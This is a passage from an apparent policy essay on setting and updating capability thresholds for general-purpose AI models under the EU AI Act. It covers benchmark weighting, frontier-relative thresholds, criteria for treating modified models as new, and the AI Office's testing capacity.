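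Recomputing the weights can change a model's legal status even if the model itself has not changed, as the removal of six faulty rows did for Qwen. Saturation makes this more likely. The formula divides each benchmark's weight by the spread of its scores, which was about 15 points for GPQA-diamond in the JRC table. If every model in a later table scored in the 90s and the spread fell to three points, each point could count up to five times as much. A difference of two questions, which is mostly chance, would then affect the total as much as ten questions did before. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, or by changing a model's status only if the old and new formulas agree.

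The legal process may be slower than the proposed schedule. A delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act may have to wait up to six months for objections, so each update might take effect just as the next was due. The Commission could try to put only the procedure for setting the numbers in the delegated act and publish the numbers separately, but a provider might challenge numbers that had not gone through the full legal process.

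### A fixed line or one that follows the frontier

A fixed threshold is predictable. A developer can aim for it or prepare for it before training starts, and a competitor's progress doesn't change whether the developer's model meets it. But as models improve, a fixed threshold covers more of them. A threshold that follows the frontier fits the Act's definition better but makes each model's status depend on other companies' models.

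The JRC table shows how much. Suppose that a new model scores 3.7, beating o3-mini's 3.11.

| Rule | Models covered before | Models covered after |
|---|---|---|
| At or above 0.99 | 9 | 10 |
| Within 1.5 of the best score | 6 | 4 |
| Five best models | 5 | 5 |

Under the second rule, this single release would exempt Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the heavier duties. Under the third, it would exempt only DeepSeek-V3.

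Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the best of the rest. But the regulator would first have to decide which models are the most advanced. The threshold would then apply that decision to new models, and there would be no independent reason for it.

*Measuring the Generality of AI Models as a Latent Factor for Legal Thresholds* accepts that some older models would lose their high-impact status as the threshold rises. This would save companies and officials effort, and the stronger models that replaced the old ones would still be covered. However, an old model does not become less dangerous when a better one is released, and anyone can keep using it if its weights are public.

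Vanschoren suggests combining a capability threshold with safety benchmarks as a partial answer. For example, a model behind the frontier may still be good at helping with cyberattacks, and a safety benchmark could keep it under the heavier duties after its general score falls below the threshold.

An alternative to automatic release is reassessment at the provider's request. Article 52(5) of the Act allows this for models that the Commission itself has designated, at the earliest six months after the decision. A similar rule for models that fall below a rising threshold would give officials time to check for specific dangers.

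So far, even simple updates appear to be difficult. The compute threshold is a single number dating from 2023, and Bertuzzi described the question of updating it as an early test of whether the rules can adapt while remaining predictable. Updating a basket of six benchmarks, with new weights and a new threshold twice a year, would be much more work.

### When a modified model needs a new test

Developers change models after release, so the regulator also has to decide when an old score no longer applies. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the JRC studies, propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. They would test the original and the modified model in the four domains of the framework for general-purpose models and add up the differences:

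distance = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

If a modification raises reasoning by 0.6 levels and lowers comprehension by 0.2, the distance is 0.8. Above some limit, which policymakers would set, the result could count as a new model. If successive updates push each ability in only one direction, their distances add up to exactly the total distance from the original model. A developer could still avoid the limit by making many small changes, unless the regulator compares every version with the last one it assessed.

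They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If that is 0.5 and the observed agreement is 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. This measure is more sensitive to narrow changes but depends heavily on the chosen questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure because general-purpose models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can perform.

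Neither measure shows whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model just below the threshold could cross it with a tiny change, while a weak model could change a lot and stay far below. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they do not address which changes would give a model systemic risk. To detect a crossing, a regulator could require a new test after a smaller change if the model's previous score was close to the threshold.

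Testing every modified version of a model would be expensive, so "Measuring the Generality of AI Models as a Latent Factor for Legal Thresholds" also looks for cheaper indicators, such as how much money, computation and data the modification took. It concludes that nobody can set limits on these without experiments, and it outlines how to run them. For example, researchers could compress several models to different degrees, measure how each ability changes, and see whether the degree of compression predicts the change.

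The Commission's guidelines already use such an indicator. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In Erben and colleagues' example, extra training made a small model much better at mathematics with about 2% of the original compute, which would be far below that limit.

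Better prompts and tools don't count as modifications in this framework, because they leave the model unchanged. They can still raise its performance, so an old score may become too low.

### Who would run the tests

The JRC proposal lets providers test their own models, which is cheap but makes independent checks important. Even honest testers can get very different results. Epoch AI lists o1-mini at 60% on GPQA-diamond, almost the same as the JRC table, but it lists o1-preview at 50%, compared with 71.7% in the JRC table. That difference alone changes the combined score by 0.71.

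The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to carry out such checks since August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the office can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. These powers are better suited to auditing doubtful results than to routinely testing every model.

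The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Its staff is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, while Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

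Running the benchmarks would take a modest share of that capacity. At the JRC study's upper guideline of three days and $1,000 per benchmark, six benchmarks would take 18 working days and $6,000 per model. Testing 30 models twice a year would need about five full-time staff and $360,000 a year, or less once the software was set up. Writing hidden questions, investigating suspicious results and defending a reclassification against a large company's lawyers would probably take much more time.

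The office could pay outside testers to do some of this work, but it would have to contract for the specific tests the law uses. Vals AI was free to drop GPQA-diamond once it no longer found the test useful, but a regulator with the test still in its formula would need someone to keep running it.
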